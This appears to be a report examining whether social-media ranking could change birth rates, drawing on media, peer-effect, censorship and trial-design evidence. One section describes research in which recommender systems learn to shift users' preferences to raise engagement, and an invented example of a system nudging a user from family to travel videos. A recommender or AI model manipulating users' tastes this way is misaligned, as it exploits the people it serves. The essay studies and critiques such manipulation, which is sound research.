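Many researchers have instead asked people about their internet use and their plans for children. *How Media Use Influences the Fertility Intentions Among Chinese Women*, for example, cites research in which women who paid more attention to news on new media had lower fertility intentions. But women who follow the news online may also be younger, more urban or more educated, and any of these could affect how many children they want.

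A survey of 979 Chinese students shows how misleading such correlations can be. In *Enhancement or suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked how far the students agreed with statements about social media, including one that what it says about the costs and duties of parenthood makes them afraid to have children. The researchers did not measure what the students had seen. Their measure of "fertility fear emotion" on social media had a seemingly strong correlation of −0.47 with the intention to have children, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none.

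A student who doesn't want children is likely to agree with that statement, even if she decided long before she opened an account, while one who looks forward to having children is likely to disagree, even if she has seen the same videos. The question therefore measures attitudes to having children as well as exposure to social media, and those attitudes will correlate with students' intentions to have children. Asking how many such posts each student had seen would be better, but the number would still partly reflect her existing tastes, because the recommender responds to them.

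## How large an effect on births could ranking have

No experiment has measured the effect of ranking on births, so any estimate has to use a figure from another medium. The best candidate comes from Brazilian television, where La Ferrara and colleagues estimate that the Globo network's signal lowered yearly births by 5 percent. Globo's soap operas showed smaller families than the ones viewers saw around them. If a change in ranking could reproduce a tenth of that contrast, and the effect shrank in proportion, births would change by 0.5 percent. That is 18,000 births a year in a country with 3.6 million, about as many as the United States has. Other reasonable assumptions give an effect close to zero or several times as large.

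### Scaling down the Brazilian figure

The estimate is a single multiplication:

change in births = 5% × share of the Brazilian contrast that ranking reproduces

| Share of the contrast | Change in births | Births a year, out of 3.6 million | Compared with the OECD fall since 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth | 0.05% | 1,800 | 0.3% |
| A tenth | 0.5% | 18,000 | 3% |
| All of it | 5% | 180,000 | 32% |

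The last column uses the median total fertility rate in the OECD, which fell by 16 percent between 2007 and 2023. Even if a change in ranking affected fertility as much as the arrival of Globo did, the effect would be only about a third the size of that fall.

The table assumes that the effect is linear, so that a tenth of the contrast has a tenth of the effect. No study has tested this. People might not notice that a feed contains slightly fewer families, in which case a small change would do nothing. Or the first few contented childless people someone sees could matter most, and a tenth of the contrast would have much more than a tenth of the effect.

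The heroines of the novelas had an average of 0.35 children, assuming the 7 percent with more than one child had two each, while Brazilian women aged 15 to 49 had 2.66. The difference is about 2.3 children, and a tenth of it is 0.23. If half the adults in a feed had two children and half had none, the average would be 1. To lower that average by 0.23, a recommender would have to raise the childless share from 50 to about 62 percent. That seems possible, given that X's ranking cut the share of posts from news organisations by more than half.

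In this example, a feed could not reproduce the whole contrast by showing smaller families. Even a feed with no parents would lower the average by only 1 child, which is 43 percent of the contrast and would mean about 2 percent fewer births. Globo could show families far smaller than its viewers' own, but a feed has less room to do so in a country where people have few children. It has more room to show larger families, though it would need to average more than three children per adult to reproduce the whole contrast.

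The estimate also depends on whether the Brazilian effect is applied to the United States as a percentage or as a number of births per 1,000 women, the same choice that complicated the dispute over *16 and Pregnant*. Globo lowered births by about 5 a year per 1,000 women. A tenth of that is half a birth per 1,000 women, or 0.9 percent of the American rate of 54, which would make the estimate 33,000 births instead of 18,000.

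Two features of the Brazilian study suggest a smaller number. Its 5 percent includes the effect of having television at all, which a change in ranking cannot reproduce. If the programmes caused only half of the fall in births, the 18,000 becomes 9,000. The second feature matters more: in the 2008 draft, the effect disappeared among women with between seven and eight years of schooling. Nearly every adult in a rich country has more schooling than that, so the Brazilian evidence, read strictly, implies no effect there.

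### How a feed differs from a soap opera

A feed could still be more persuasive than a novela because it is personalized. Globo's effect appeared to be about 1.7 times as large among women close in age to a leading character, although that result may be flawed. A recommender can show every user people who match their age, city and income, and many users spend hours a day on it.

A recommender also learns from users' responses, so a temporary intervention can change what people see even after it ends. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised trial of a temporary campaign to promote a social good on a platform. Users' feeds and engagement remained different after the campaign ended because the recommender had learned from their responses to it. The trial didn't measure whether the altered feeds changed anything in users' lives.

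However, users can resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their own tastes. Under some conditions, the recommendations eventually stop having any direct effect on their opinions. This is a mathematical result about imagined users, but many real users scroll past what they dislike. Many posts also show no families, and people who use one app still see other apps, television, relatives and neighbours. If a platform supplied a quarter of the family life a person sees, changing its ranking might have only a quarter of the estimated effect.

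It is unclear whether births are low because people want few children. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Demographic Dead End* (2026), a report from a pro-family think tank, says that Americans aspire to have 2.4 children each, while the total fertility rate is below 1.6. If the obstacle is money, housing or the lack of a partner, videos of happy families will not remove it. A feed that made people want fewer children could also have little effect at first, because many already have fewer than they want.

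The direction of the effect could even differ from Brazil's. *Low Fertility Around the World* (Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum, 2026) compares surveys of social norms with birth rates. Outside the rich world, fertility tends to be higher where people agree more strongly that having children is a duty to society, but among rich countries it tends to be lower where agreement is stronger. These are only correlations, but they are a reason to doubt that promoting traditional families in a rich country would raise births.

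Research on immigrants gives a rough upper limit on the effect, since a culture includes parents, religion and years of family gatherings, and should have much more influence than a feed. According to studies that Nakakuni and colleagues review, immigrants in Germany had between 0.15 and 0.5 more children over their lives for each extra child per woman in their country of origin. If the families shown in a feed had the same influence, lowering their average number of children by 0.23 would mean 0.03 to 0.12 fewer children per woman, or 2 to 7 percent of today's American rate.

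### Do births spread from person to person?

If one couple having a baby encourages their friends to have one too, a small effect of ranking on births could grow as it spreads. Economists call the ratio of the final effect to the initial effect a social multiplier.

De Paola, Nisticò and Scoppa (2025), in *Workplace Peer Effects in Fertility Decisions*, looked for such an effect among more than 11 million employees in Italy. A 2015 reform gave new recruits at larger firms less job security, and those recruits had fewer children. Employees hired earlier kept their old protection, so the reform should have changed their births only through their colleagues. When the share of colleagues who had a baby rose by 1 percentage point, an employee's own chance of having one the following year rose by 0.4 points. If that held across society, 10 extra births would lead to 4 more, those 4 to another 1.6,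 and so on:

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 1.67

This multiplier would turn 18,000 births into 30,000. But applying it to the Brazilian figure would count some births twice, because the 5 percent already includes women influenced by their neighbours. A multiplier should raise the estimate only if the effects of a feed spread further than those of a television signal.

The figure of 0.4 is also uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond what the reform did. Even if all of an employee's colleagues had been hired under the new rules, the colleagues' fertility would have been only about 2 percent lower, whereas a change of 1 percentage point is roughly a quarter of the average. Working beside insecure colleagues might also make people nervous about their own jobs. To address this, De Paola et al. used colleagues' access to childcare as a second instrument and got similar results. They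 also found no effect from colleagues at other sites of the same firm. Colleagues influenced only first births, and the influence was weaker for women, especially those whose colleagues were women.

*Playing the Fertility Game at Work*, a working paper on Danish workplaces by Ciliberto, Miller and colleagues, however, found that births among coworkers made women less likely, on average, to have a child. If every 10 births prevented 2 others, the multiplier would be 1 ÷ 1.2, or 0.83, and the 18,000 would fall to 15,000.

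Siblings allow a cleaner test, because chance affects how many children a brother or sister has. Parents whose first two children are both boys or both girls are more likely to have a third. Hart and Cools (2019), in *Identifying interaction effects using random fertility shocks*, used this fact and the births of twins to study about 170,000 Norwegians. A sibling's third child had no significant effect on how many children the people studied had, except perhaps among firstborn women. A sibling's third child may have less influence than a first, so the study does not rule out a multiplier for people starting a family.

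Preliminary results from Hu, Huttunen and colleagues (2025), in *Family Peer Effects in Fertility*, suggest that people learn from their siblings' experience as well as imitating them. The economists studied about 13 million pairs of siblings in the early twentieth-century United States and 5 million in Finland. People whose sibling's first birth produced twins went on to have, on average, 0.03 fewer children in the United States and 0.06 fewer in Finland. When siblings had an extra child because of the sexes of their earlier ones, it made no difference to how many children people had. One explanation is that people saw how exhausting babies can be when a sibling had twins. By analogy, a feed could lower births by showing how hard parenthood is, even if it showed plenty of large families.

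Influence may also require a real relationship. Balbo and Barban (2014), in *Does Fertility Behavior Spread among Friends?*, followed 1,726 American women from their teens to about age 30. A woman became more likely to have a first child after a friend from school had one, but births to schoolmates who had never been her friends made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for how people choose their friends. If strangers in a feed are more like those schoolmates than like friends, ranking might affect births mostly through whether it shows people their friends' newborns.

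Friends tend to resemble each other, which makes their influence easy to overestimate. *A data-driven approach shows that individuals' characteristics are more important* reports that people's own characteristics predict their wishes about children better than their social networks do. Overall, the research supports some influence between people who are close, but it doesn't provide a standard multiplier that could be applied to a feed.

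### The cost of a longer session

Ranking could also lower births by keeping people on their phones, whatever the posts are about. This effect needs a separate estimate, because the Brazilian comparison concerns the families shown on screen, not the time spent watching.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on births. They find that the American total fertility rate fell 23.8 percent between 2007 and 2023, and in their simulation, cheaper phones account for 43 percent of the recent decline. Together, these figures imply that phones lowered births by about 10 percent. Over roughly the same period, people aged 25 to 34 added 34 minutes a day of games and computer leisure. If the extra minutes caused the whole effect, each extra daily minute lowered births by about 0.3 percent.

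At that rate, the alternative rankings in the six-month trial on Facebook, Reddit and X would hardly change the number of births. The largest change in daily use was 22 seconds, which corresponds to 0.1 percent of births, or about 4,000 a year. A ranking that increased use by ten minutes a day would lower births by 3 percent, or 108,000. These figures depend on the simulation's central assumption that phones take time from relationships. If the extra minutes replaced television instead, births would fall far less, if at all.

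Suppose a ranking that promoted happy families raised births by 0.5 percent through its content. If it also held users' attention for two more minutes a day, the lost time would cancel the gain.

### Which way would an optimiser push?

The ranking could change in either direction, and a system that learns to maximise engagement might favour one direction without anyone choosing it. This is because a recommender can perform better either by predicting users' tastes more accurately or by changing those tastes so that they are easier to predict or satisfy.

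In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when software learns to use the second way. In one test, a program repeatedly played a game against its own previous move. Defecting earned it an extra half point immediately but lowered its score in the next round by a full point. A program trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then kept the same reward but trained many copies in parallel, regularly replacing the worst performers with copies of the best. The programs often learned to cooperate, because those that had cooperated earlier had higher scores when the worst performers were replaced.

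A similar pattern appeared in a simulated news service, where seeing an article made users more interested in its topic. The selection method improved the predictions but also changed users' interests faster and further. It also changed who used the service, because people who disliked their recommendations gradually left. This change in users matters when interpreting any real platform, because if parents leave an app, its remaining users will have fewer children on average even if the app has not affected any births.

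Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each program between groups of users, so that it would not benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a "myopic" recommender, which maximises the immediate response, with one that maximises engagement over a longer period. In the simulation, users with certain tastes were more predictable and therefore easier to engage. Both systems moved users towards those tastes, but the long-term one moved them further.

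| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same items by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term system earned the most engagement by showing people things they would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this but also reduced engagement somewhat. However, Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would increase engagement, and they note that nobody has measured how much such manipulation happens in practice.

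The following invented example applies the idea to family content. A user who likes family videos watches for 40 minutes a day, while users who like travel videos watch for 50. The system can show her travel videos for a week. She watches for only 30 minutes a day that week, but there is a one in five chance that she comes to prefer travel. Otherwise it goes back to family videos. After the first week her expected viewing is:

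0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 40 = 42 minutes a day

| Period over which the system maximises viewing | Average if it keeps showing family videos | Average if it tries travel first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 40 | 30 |
| 3 weeks | 40 | 38 |
| 6 weeks | 40 | 40 |
| 12 weeks | 40 | 41 |

A system does best by leaving the viewer's taste alone if it looks less than six weeks ahead, and by trying to change it if it looks further. The calculation doesn't take children into account, so if family videos kept people watching longer than travel videos, the same system would push travel fans towards family videos.

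Some platforms now optimise for longer-term behaviour than clicks. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube switched its main target from clicks to watch time and session length around 2011–2012. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that a live platform improved retention by training its recommender on what users did later in a session. The engineers used these nearer signals because retention is difficult to optimise directly. Training of this kind covers a longer period than training on clicks, but the period may still be too short for the system to be rewarded for changing someone's wish for children.

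It is unknown whether platforms would earn more by making users keener on having children or less keen. People without children may have more free time to scroll, but parents also scroll while feeding a baby at night. Carroll and colleagues point out that people with strong tastes can be easier to engage than people with neutral ones, so a recommender might make some users keener on family life and others keener on avoiding it. The two effects could roughly cancel out in the national birth rate while still changing many lives.

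### A side effect or a target

If ranking affects births only as a by-product of maximizing engagement, that goal limits how large the effect can be. In the example, a system with a three-week horizon would not try travel videos, because viewing would fall from 40 to 38 minutes. An owner or government that wanted to change people's tastes could order the change anyway, giving up 5 percent of viewing to change the tastes of one user in five.

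A deliberate target could also push everyone in the same direction, so the effects would not cancel out. The simplest method would be to add a bonus for family posts to the ranking formula. Births come too late to be a practical training signal, so engineers who wanted a system to learn the target would probably train it on a substitute, such as the time users spend on baby videos. The system might then become very good at finding people who enjoy baby videos but don't intend to have children.

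*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, compared with how those preferences would have developed under a baseline system. The limits could cover both intended changes and side effects. Someone would still have to choose the baseline. For family content, it could be a chronological feed, a random feed or last year's ranking, and each could give a different estimate of the shift.

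### Fewer children or later ones

The Brazilian figure probably reflects smaller families, not later births. A feed that mainly influenced people in their twenties could instead change when they have children.

Research on social influence also suggests an effect on the timing of births. Balbo and Barban found that the effect of a friend's baby peaked after about two years and then faded. Hu and colleagues found that siblings tend to have children in the same year, with an effect of about 5 percent. However, when one sibling had an extra child they wanted, the others did not go on to have larger families.

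A very small delay in childbearing is enough to produce the headline estimate of a 0.5 percent fall in births. A one-year delay spread over ten years lowers yearly births by 10 percent while it lasts, so a 0.5 percent fall requires the average age at childbearing to rise by less than two days a year. After ten years, people would be having the same number of children about 18 days later, but the yearly statistics would show a total of 180,000 fewer births. Similarly, a ranking that led couples to have their children slightly earlier could raise births by 0.5 percent for as long as the average age kept falling, and a government could easily mistake this for a return to larger families.

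## Governments that direct what media say about family

China and Russia have both ordered media and internet companies to suppress content that might discourage people from having children. Neither order has had a measurable effect on births so far. The evidence that persuasion can raise births comes mainly from the cases of two religious leaders. In the better-studied case, couples seem to have had children sooner without having more of them.

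### China's campaign against "marriage fears"

On 12 February 2026, just before the Chinese New Year holiday, China's internet regulator announced a month-long clean-up of online content. The targets included posts that amplify "marriage fears" and "childbearing anxiety", false rumours, displays of wealth and low-quality AI content, according to *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. The regulator told platforms to monitor their home pages, trending lists, news feeds and comments more closely and to remove harmful material on their own initiative. It also urged them to set up task forces and threatened to punish sites that hosted such material, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2026).

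The regulator said it wanted a festive and positive atmosphere for the holiday. News agencies linked the crackdown to births, including AFP in *China cracks down on anti-marriage social media content* (2026). They were probably right, since the Chinese authorities have also promised to foster "positive attitudes towards marriage and childbearing" (Reuters, *China aims to stabilise number of new births with policy support*, 2026).

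One case shows how broadly platforms applied the order. On 5 February, a week before the regulator announced the campaign, the comedian Xiao Pa joked on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, that she had been in bed with a fever for two days, and that with a husband and children she would have had to get up and cook for them. Weibo muted her account. Thornton's *Why Xi's Pro-Natalist Turn is Failing* reports that Weibo's moderators explained on 27 February that she had breached the campaign's requirements by inciting hostility between the sexes and creating anxiety about marriage and childbirth. Posts supporting her also disappeared, according to Lingua Sinica, which covers Chinese media.

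It is too early to look for an effect on births, because babies conceived during the campaign were due in November and December 2026. Even then, an effect would be very hard to see. Chinese births fell by 17 percent, from 9.54 million in 2024 to 7.92 million in 2025. If the campaign raised births by 0.5 percent, the earlier estimate for a tenth of Globo's effect, it would add about 40,000 babies a year, or one-fortieth of the fall in 2025. The government is also paying childcare subsidies, which could separately affect births. Marriages, which respond faster than births, were 7.5 percent lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but nobody knows what they would have been without the campaign.

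China has also begun to regulate AI companions, software that might replace a partner. *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026) describes new rules that reportedly aim to stop people from becoming emotionally dependent on the software.

### Russia's ban on promoting childlessness

Russia's parliament passed a ban on "childfree propaganda" on 12 November 2024, and President Vladimir Putin signed it on 23 November. The ban covers the internet, news media, films and advertising. Individuals can be fined up to 400,000 roubles (about $3,800 at the time) and organisations up to 5 million, and foreigners can be deported. Officials said one purpose was to raise the birth rate, according to International IDEA's *“Childfree propaganda” criminalized* (2024).

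In the Memorial Centre's *The State Duma passed a law banning childlessness propaganda* (2024), the lawyer Anastasia Zakharova explains that the banned propaganda includes making a refusal to have children seem attractive, arousing interest in it, or presenting childlessness as socially equal to parenthood. Legislators considered exempting people who refuse for medical, religious or financial reasons, but they exempted only monasticism and its vow of celibacy. Two years earlier, the government had declined to support a similar bill because it did not define voluntary childlessness.

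Courts appear to have used the ban sparingly. Kyiv Post described a fine of 50,000 roubles for a woman in Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, as reportedly the first under the ban. Official statistics for the first half of 2025 record 104 cases and penalties for 67 people and organisations, but they combine childlessness with "LGBT propaganda" and other offences, according to the Urania Institute's *Russian courts fine citizens 21 million rubles for LGBT propaganda*. The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of the ban's effect, because people who fear a fine may stay silent. Zakharova reports that many online groups about the difficulties of motherhood closed before parliament's final vote.

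In 2026 the Russian authorities began telling media what to show as well. In August the largest studios and media companies received draft guidelines for films, series and online content that would strengthen the family, according to *Семейное кино в России разложили на лайфхаки* (Аргументы Недели, 2026). The guidelines are nominally voluntary, but film critics quoted in *Для российских кинопроизводителей разработали рекомендации по освещению темы семьи* (BFM.ru, 2026) said that earlier recommendations had become compulsory in practice. Public-service advertising will have to show prosperous families with many children, according to *Традиционные ценности* (Euronews, 2026). Brazilian novelas did nearly the opposite, showing small families as the prosperous ones.

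No one has estimated the ban's effect on births, and it would be hard to do. The ban, like *16 and Pregnant*, reached the whole country at once, and the war in Ukraine has affected couples' plans over the same period.

Turkey has milder controls. Its broadcasting law requires programmes to respect the protection of the family but doesn't set a target for births. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has long urged couples to have at least three children, and he declared 2025 the Year of the Family.

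### Removing posts and reordering them

The Russian ban and the Chinese campaign mainly concern which posts are allowed. Removing posts changes the content a recommender can choose from, so any resulting change in births would be a content effect. A government that wanted a ranking effect would have to tell platforms which remaining posts to rank higher or lower.

Since March 2022, China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation have required platforms to promote content that fits "mainstream values" in prominent places, such as an app's first screen and its trending lists. In an earlier clean-up campaign, the regulator told platforms not to use algorithms to promote illegal or harmful content. These rules don't mention births, but a platform that ranked content about happy families higher in its feed could reasonably claim to be following them. Outsiders cannot tell whether any platform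 has done so. The 2022 provisions also give users the right to switch off personalised recommendations.

A removal order can also change ranking indirectly, because platforms have a reason to hide posts that are probably legal. Suppose a video about the exhaustion of early motherhood would earn a Russian platform 2,000 roubles in advertising, and there is a one in a thousand chance that a court would fine the platform 5 million roubles for it. The expected fine is:

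0.001 × 5,000,000 = 5,000 roubles

The platform would do better to keep the video out of people's feeds, although it is 99.9 percent certain to be legal. The fear of a fine would work like a negative weight in a ranking formula.

A bill before the Russian parliament would fine those who spread material that discredits traditional values, which by presidential decree include "a strong family" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Russian lawmakers move to start fining ordinary citizens for ‘discrediting traditional values’*, 2026). Services that removed the material within 24 hours would not be punished. They could therefore leave a doubtful video up until someone complained, but would have little reason to defend it afterwards. It is unclear whom the bill would affect. One of its sponsors said that it was aimed at owners of social media accounts and audiovisual services, while lawyers cited in *Можно ли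 получить штраф за пост о чайлдфри?* (Балабанова, 2026) think that it covers those who own or run the services, not ordinary users.

### Has persuasion ever raised births?

Most of the media studies described so far found that exposure lowered births. The best evidence of an increase comes from Pope John Paul II's visit to Brazil in October 1991, during which he spoke against contraception. *Persuasion* (Bassi and Rasul, 2017) uses a large health survey that happened to be under way in Brazil at the time, comparing women interviewed shortly before the visit with those interviewed during it or shortly after.

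Women interviewed after the Pope's visit were over 40 percent less likely to say they intended to use contraception than women interviewed before it, and unprotected sex was 30 percent more frequent. Women might have been reluctant to admit to using contraception just after hearing the Pope condemn it. Survey teams also travel from place to place, so the women they met in November may have differed from those they met in September. Births are harder to misreport, and Bassi and Rasul used later surveys to find a rise in births nine months after the visit, equivalent to a 1.6 percent larger birth cohort.

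When they followed women for longer, however, they found that the visit had led women to have children earlier, but not to have more of them. Suppose that in a country with 1,000 births a year, 16 couples have a baby this year instead of next. The country records 1,016 births this year and 984 the next. The two-year total is 2,000, the same as it would have been anyway.

The other case is from Georgia. In late 2007 Patriarch Ilia II, the head of the Georgian Orthodox Church, promised to personally baptise and become godfather to the third and later children of married Orthodox couples. According to official figures published at the time, births rose 29 percent, from about 49,000 in 2007 to about 63,000 in 2009. By 2012 they had fallen to about 57,000.

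A 29 percent increase is far larger than anything the media studies found, which is a reason to doubt that one promise caused all of it. Georgia was also recovering from the economic collapse of the 1990s, and people born in the larger generations of the 1980s were reaching the usual age for having children. The promise applied only to third and later children in Orthodox families, so if it was the cause, those births should have risen much more than first births or births in Georgia's Muslim minority. The later decline suggests that some couples had only had a child sooner than planned, although births stayed above their 2007 level. The patriarch also gave parents something they valued, so his offer was closer to a reward than to a message.

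Both men were also widely revered, and a government asking for more babies may not be. After China announced its three-child policy in 2021, the state news agency Xinhua asked readers whether they were ready for it. About 90 percent chose "not considering it at all", and Xinhua deleted the poll. Three years later, a health ministry account published an article claiming that pregnancy makes women smarter, then removed it after readers mocked it. People who answer such polls are not a representative sample, but these episodes show that official encouragement can be ridiculed. Thornton also cites a survey of about 2,300 young Chinese adults. Among respondents who had siblings and whose parents had resented the one-child policy, trust in local government and the wish for children were both lower.

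Governments have had more success lowering fertility than raising it, though seldom by persuasion alone. China's total fertility rate fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.8 in 1977, before the one-child policy. During that time the state promoted the slogan "later, longer, fewer", set population targets and supplied cheap contraceptives, so the slogan's own contribution is unknown. Brazil's rate fell by about the same amount without any such policy, but took three times as long. Contraceptives make it easy to act on a new wish for fewer children, while someone persuaded to want a third child still needs a willing partner, a larger home and the money to raise the child.

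### Public policy or manipulation?

Defenders of these campaigns regard them as ordinary public policy. The Chinese cabinet calls population a foundation of economic and social development, and a shrinking workforce makes pensions harder to fund. Governments routinely use advertising to discourage smoking or encourage vaccination, and many have promoted smaller families. Anyone who approved of the family planning broadcasts in Burkina Faso needs a reason to object when a government promotes larger families.

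Some defenders also argue that the online debate is already distorted. Liang Jianzhang, the founder of the Chinese travel company Ctrip, says that comments against having children outnumber those in favour by 10 to 1 on major platforms. He and a co-author called on the government to work with platforms on creating a more favourable atmosphere. In the sample of Douyin videos described earlier, only half the comments were against having children, so Liang's ratio would hold there only if most of the others were neutral. Russian legislators make a moral argument. The speaker of parliament, Vyacheslav Volodin, said that new generations should "grow up oriented toward traditional family values", as 7x7 reported in *State Duma adopts the law prohibiting "childfree propaganda"* (2024).

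Critics object mainly to the suppression of other people's views. Zakharova argues that the Russian ban violates the rights to free expression and equal treatment in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and is vague enough to cover accounts of how hard motherhood is. She also expects it to make information about abortion, and possibly contraception, harder to find. FIDH's *Russia* (2024), a statement by an international federation of human rights groups, calls the ban a direct threat to women's sexual and reproductive rights.

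The comparison with Burkina Faso only partly supports the defenders, because that campaign mostly gave women information that helped them do what they already wanted. A government can openly advertise parenthood on those terms, and people can ignore or dispute the advertisement. Silencing Xiao Pa instead removed a complaint that many Weibo users recognised from their own homes, and a couple who decide to have a child without hearing such complaints know less about what they are choosing.

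A secret change to a feed is harder to defend than either, even if it removes nothing. People discount an advertisement because they know who paid for it. If a platform quietly shows someone more happy families, she may conclude that most people her age are having children and enjoying it, and she has no reason to discount what looks like her friends' ordinary lives. Every feed has to put something first, so no ranking is neutral, but that doesn't justify hiding a ranking's purpose from the people it is meant to influence.

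### Owners who need not announce anything

A platform's owner could make such a change without passing a law or telling anyone. In the invented example of the newborn's photograph and the complaint about childcare, multiplying every baby photograph's score by 1.34 would have been enough to rank the newborn's photograph first under X's 2023 weights. To users, this would look the same as a change in what their friends were posting.

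There seems to be no documented case of an owner secretly changing how family content is ranked, but owners have intervened in ranking for other reasons. In February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000, after he complained that one of them had drawn fewer views than a post by President Joe Biden. Musk, who owns the company, often posts warnings about falling birth rates. Boosting all his posts would have spread those warnings too, whether or not he intended it.

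## How the effect of a recommender on births could be measured and audited

A randomised trial could measure the effect of ranking on births, but it would need about 11 million women in each group to detect a change of 0.5 percent, the earlier estimate for a tenth of Globo's effect. Only the largest platforms have that many users. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess the harm they might do, but it does not clearly require them to consider births.

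### How many women a trial would need

Most women do not have a baby in any given year, so in a small group the birth rate varies a lot by chance. The number of women needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here *p* is a woman's chance of giving birth in a year, and *d* is the smallest change the trial should be able to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. With 54 births a year per 1,000 women, *p* is 0.054. A 5 percent change in that is 0.0027, so:

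n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.0511 ÷ 0.0027² ≈ 110,000

| Change in births | Change per 1,000 women | Women needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 9 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 110,000 |
| 1% | 0.54 | 2.7 million |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 11 million |

Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many women. The six-month trial on Facebook, Reddit and X had 9,386 participants in six groups. Even if the groups had been equal in size and included only women of childbearing age, comparing two of them over a full year could have detected only a change of about 42 percent or more.

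Researchers could study fewer women by choosing those who are more likely to have a baby. The American birth rate at ages 25 to 34 is about 92 per 1,000, so detecting a 0.5 percent change would require about 6 million women in that age group instead of 11 million. Researchers could also follow women for longer, since five years of births from 2.2 million women provide roughly as much information as one year from 11 million. A longer trial would also help show whether women were having fewer children or only having them later.

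### Partners, friends and whole regions

The formula assumes that a woman's feed affects only her own births. In practice her partner also helps decide whether to have a child, and his feed can influence him. Suppose a new ranking lowers births by 0.5 percent when both partners have it, with half the effect coming through each partner's feed. If a platform assigns users one at a time, women in both groups are equally likely to have a partner with the new ranking. The partners' feeds then lower births by the same amount in both groups, and the comparison shows a fall of only 0.25 percent. Detecting that would take 44 million women per group.

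Friends cause the same problem, since a woman may be influenced by a friend's baby or by what a friend has watched. Video makers also cause it, because if the new ranking rewards videos about family life, they will make more of them, and users who still have the old ranking will see some.

The usual remedy for this interference is to assign whole regions, so that most couples and friends have the same ranking. But women in one region also share employers, rents and local customs, so their births rise and fall together and each additional woman adds less information. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by the design effect:

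design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of women in each region and ρ is the within-region correlation, a measure of how much more alike two women from the same region are than two women chosen from anywhere. If each region has 50,000 women and ρ is 0.0001, the design effect is:

1 + 49,999 × 0.0001 = 6.0

The trial would then need 66 million women per group, or 132 million in all. That is roughly twice the number of women aged 15 to 44 in the United States. CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026) reports 3,606,400 births in 2025, at a rate of 53.1 per 1,000 women in that age group, which implies about 68 million women.

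Even a correlation of 0.0001 means that regional birth rates typically differ by about 2.3 births per 1,000 women for reasons other than chance. Real differences can be larger. In the study of German broadband, fertility typically differed between counties by about 9 percent, equivalent to 5 births per 1,000 women at American rates. Researchers can reasonably assume a correlation of 0.0001 only if they can use each region's past births to account for most of these differences.

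Smaller regions would reduce the sample, as the table shows for a 0.5 percent change.

| Women per region | Design effect | Women needed in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 44 million |
| 50,000 | 6 | 132 million |
| 500,000 | 51 | 1.1 billion |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because large regions tend to resemble each other more than small ones do. Small regions also have the disadvantage that more couples and friendships cross their borders. Regional birth rates include women who do not use the app. If half the women in a region use it and the others are unaffected, the effect on the region is half the effect on users, and the trial needs four times as many women.

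A regional trial could still detect a fairly large effect. If a platform divided the United States into regions of 50,000 women, one year of births would be enough to detect a change of about 0.7 percent. Detecting an effect as large as Globo's 5 percent would take only about 13 regions in each group, plus a few more because results from so few regions are unreliable.

### What each kind of study can show

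| Method | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long holdout, linked to birth registers | Effect of ranking on users' own births | Misses effects that users share with partners and friends |
| Staggered launch in randomly chosen regions | Effect of ranking on all births in a region | Misses changes much smaller than 1 percent |
| Donated user data | What real people see | Cannot separate the effect of the feed from the user's tastes |
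| Test accounts | How the system responds to a given kind of user | Involves no real people, so shows no effect on anyone |
| Surveys within a trial | Early changes in time use, relationships and plans | These changes may not lead to births |

Some platforms have already run the first kind of experiment without looking at births. They withhold a feature from a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout, to measure the feature's long-run effect. Twitter kept nearly 2 million accounts on a chronological feed. If 500,000 of them had belonged to women of childbearing age in countries with good birth records, Twitter could have compared these women with many millions of other users. The birth rate in such a large comparison group would hardly vary by chance, so the holdout would need only half as many women as the formula gives. Twitter could have detected a 1.7 percent change in births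 over one year, or a 0.7 percent change over five years.

Such a holdout measures the difference between ranking and no ranking, including any change in time spent on the app. To isolate the effect of family posts, the platform would have to change only the prominence of those posts and check that users did not stay online longer. It should also recruit new users, because existing users may already follow accounts that a ranked feed showed them.

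Launching the new ranking region by region solves the problem of partners and friends being shown different rankings. The platform chooses the order of the regions at random and leaves a long gap between the first and the last. The earliest births that the ranking could affect come about nine months after it starts, so counting a full year of them takes about 21 months. If every region has the new ranking after six months, researchers have almost nothing to compare. During the gap, any other changes to the app would have to reach all regions at the same time.

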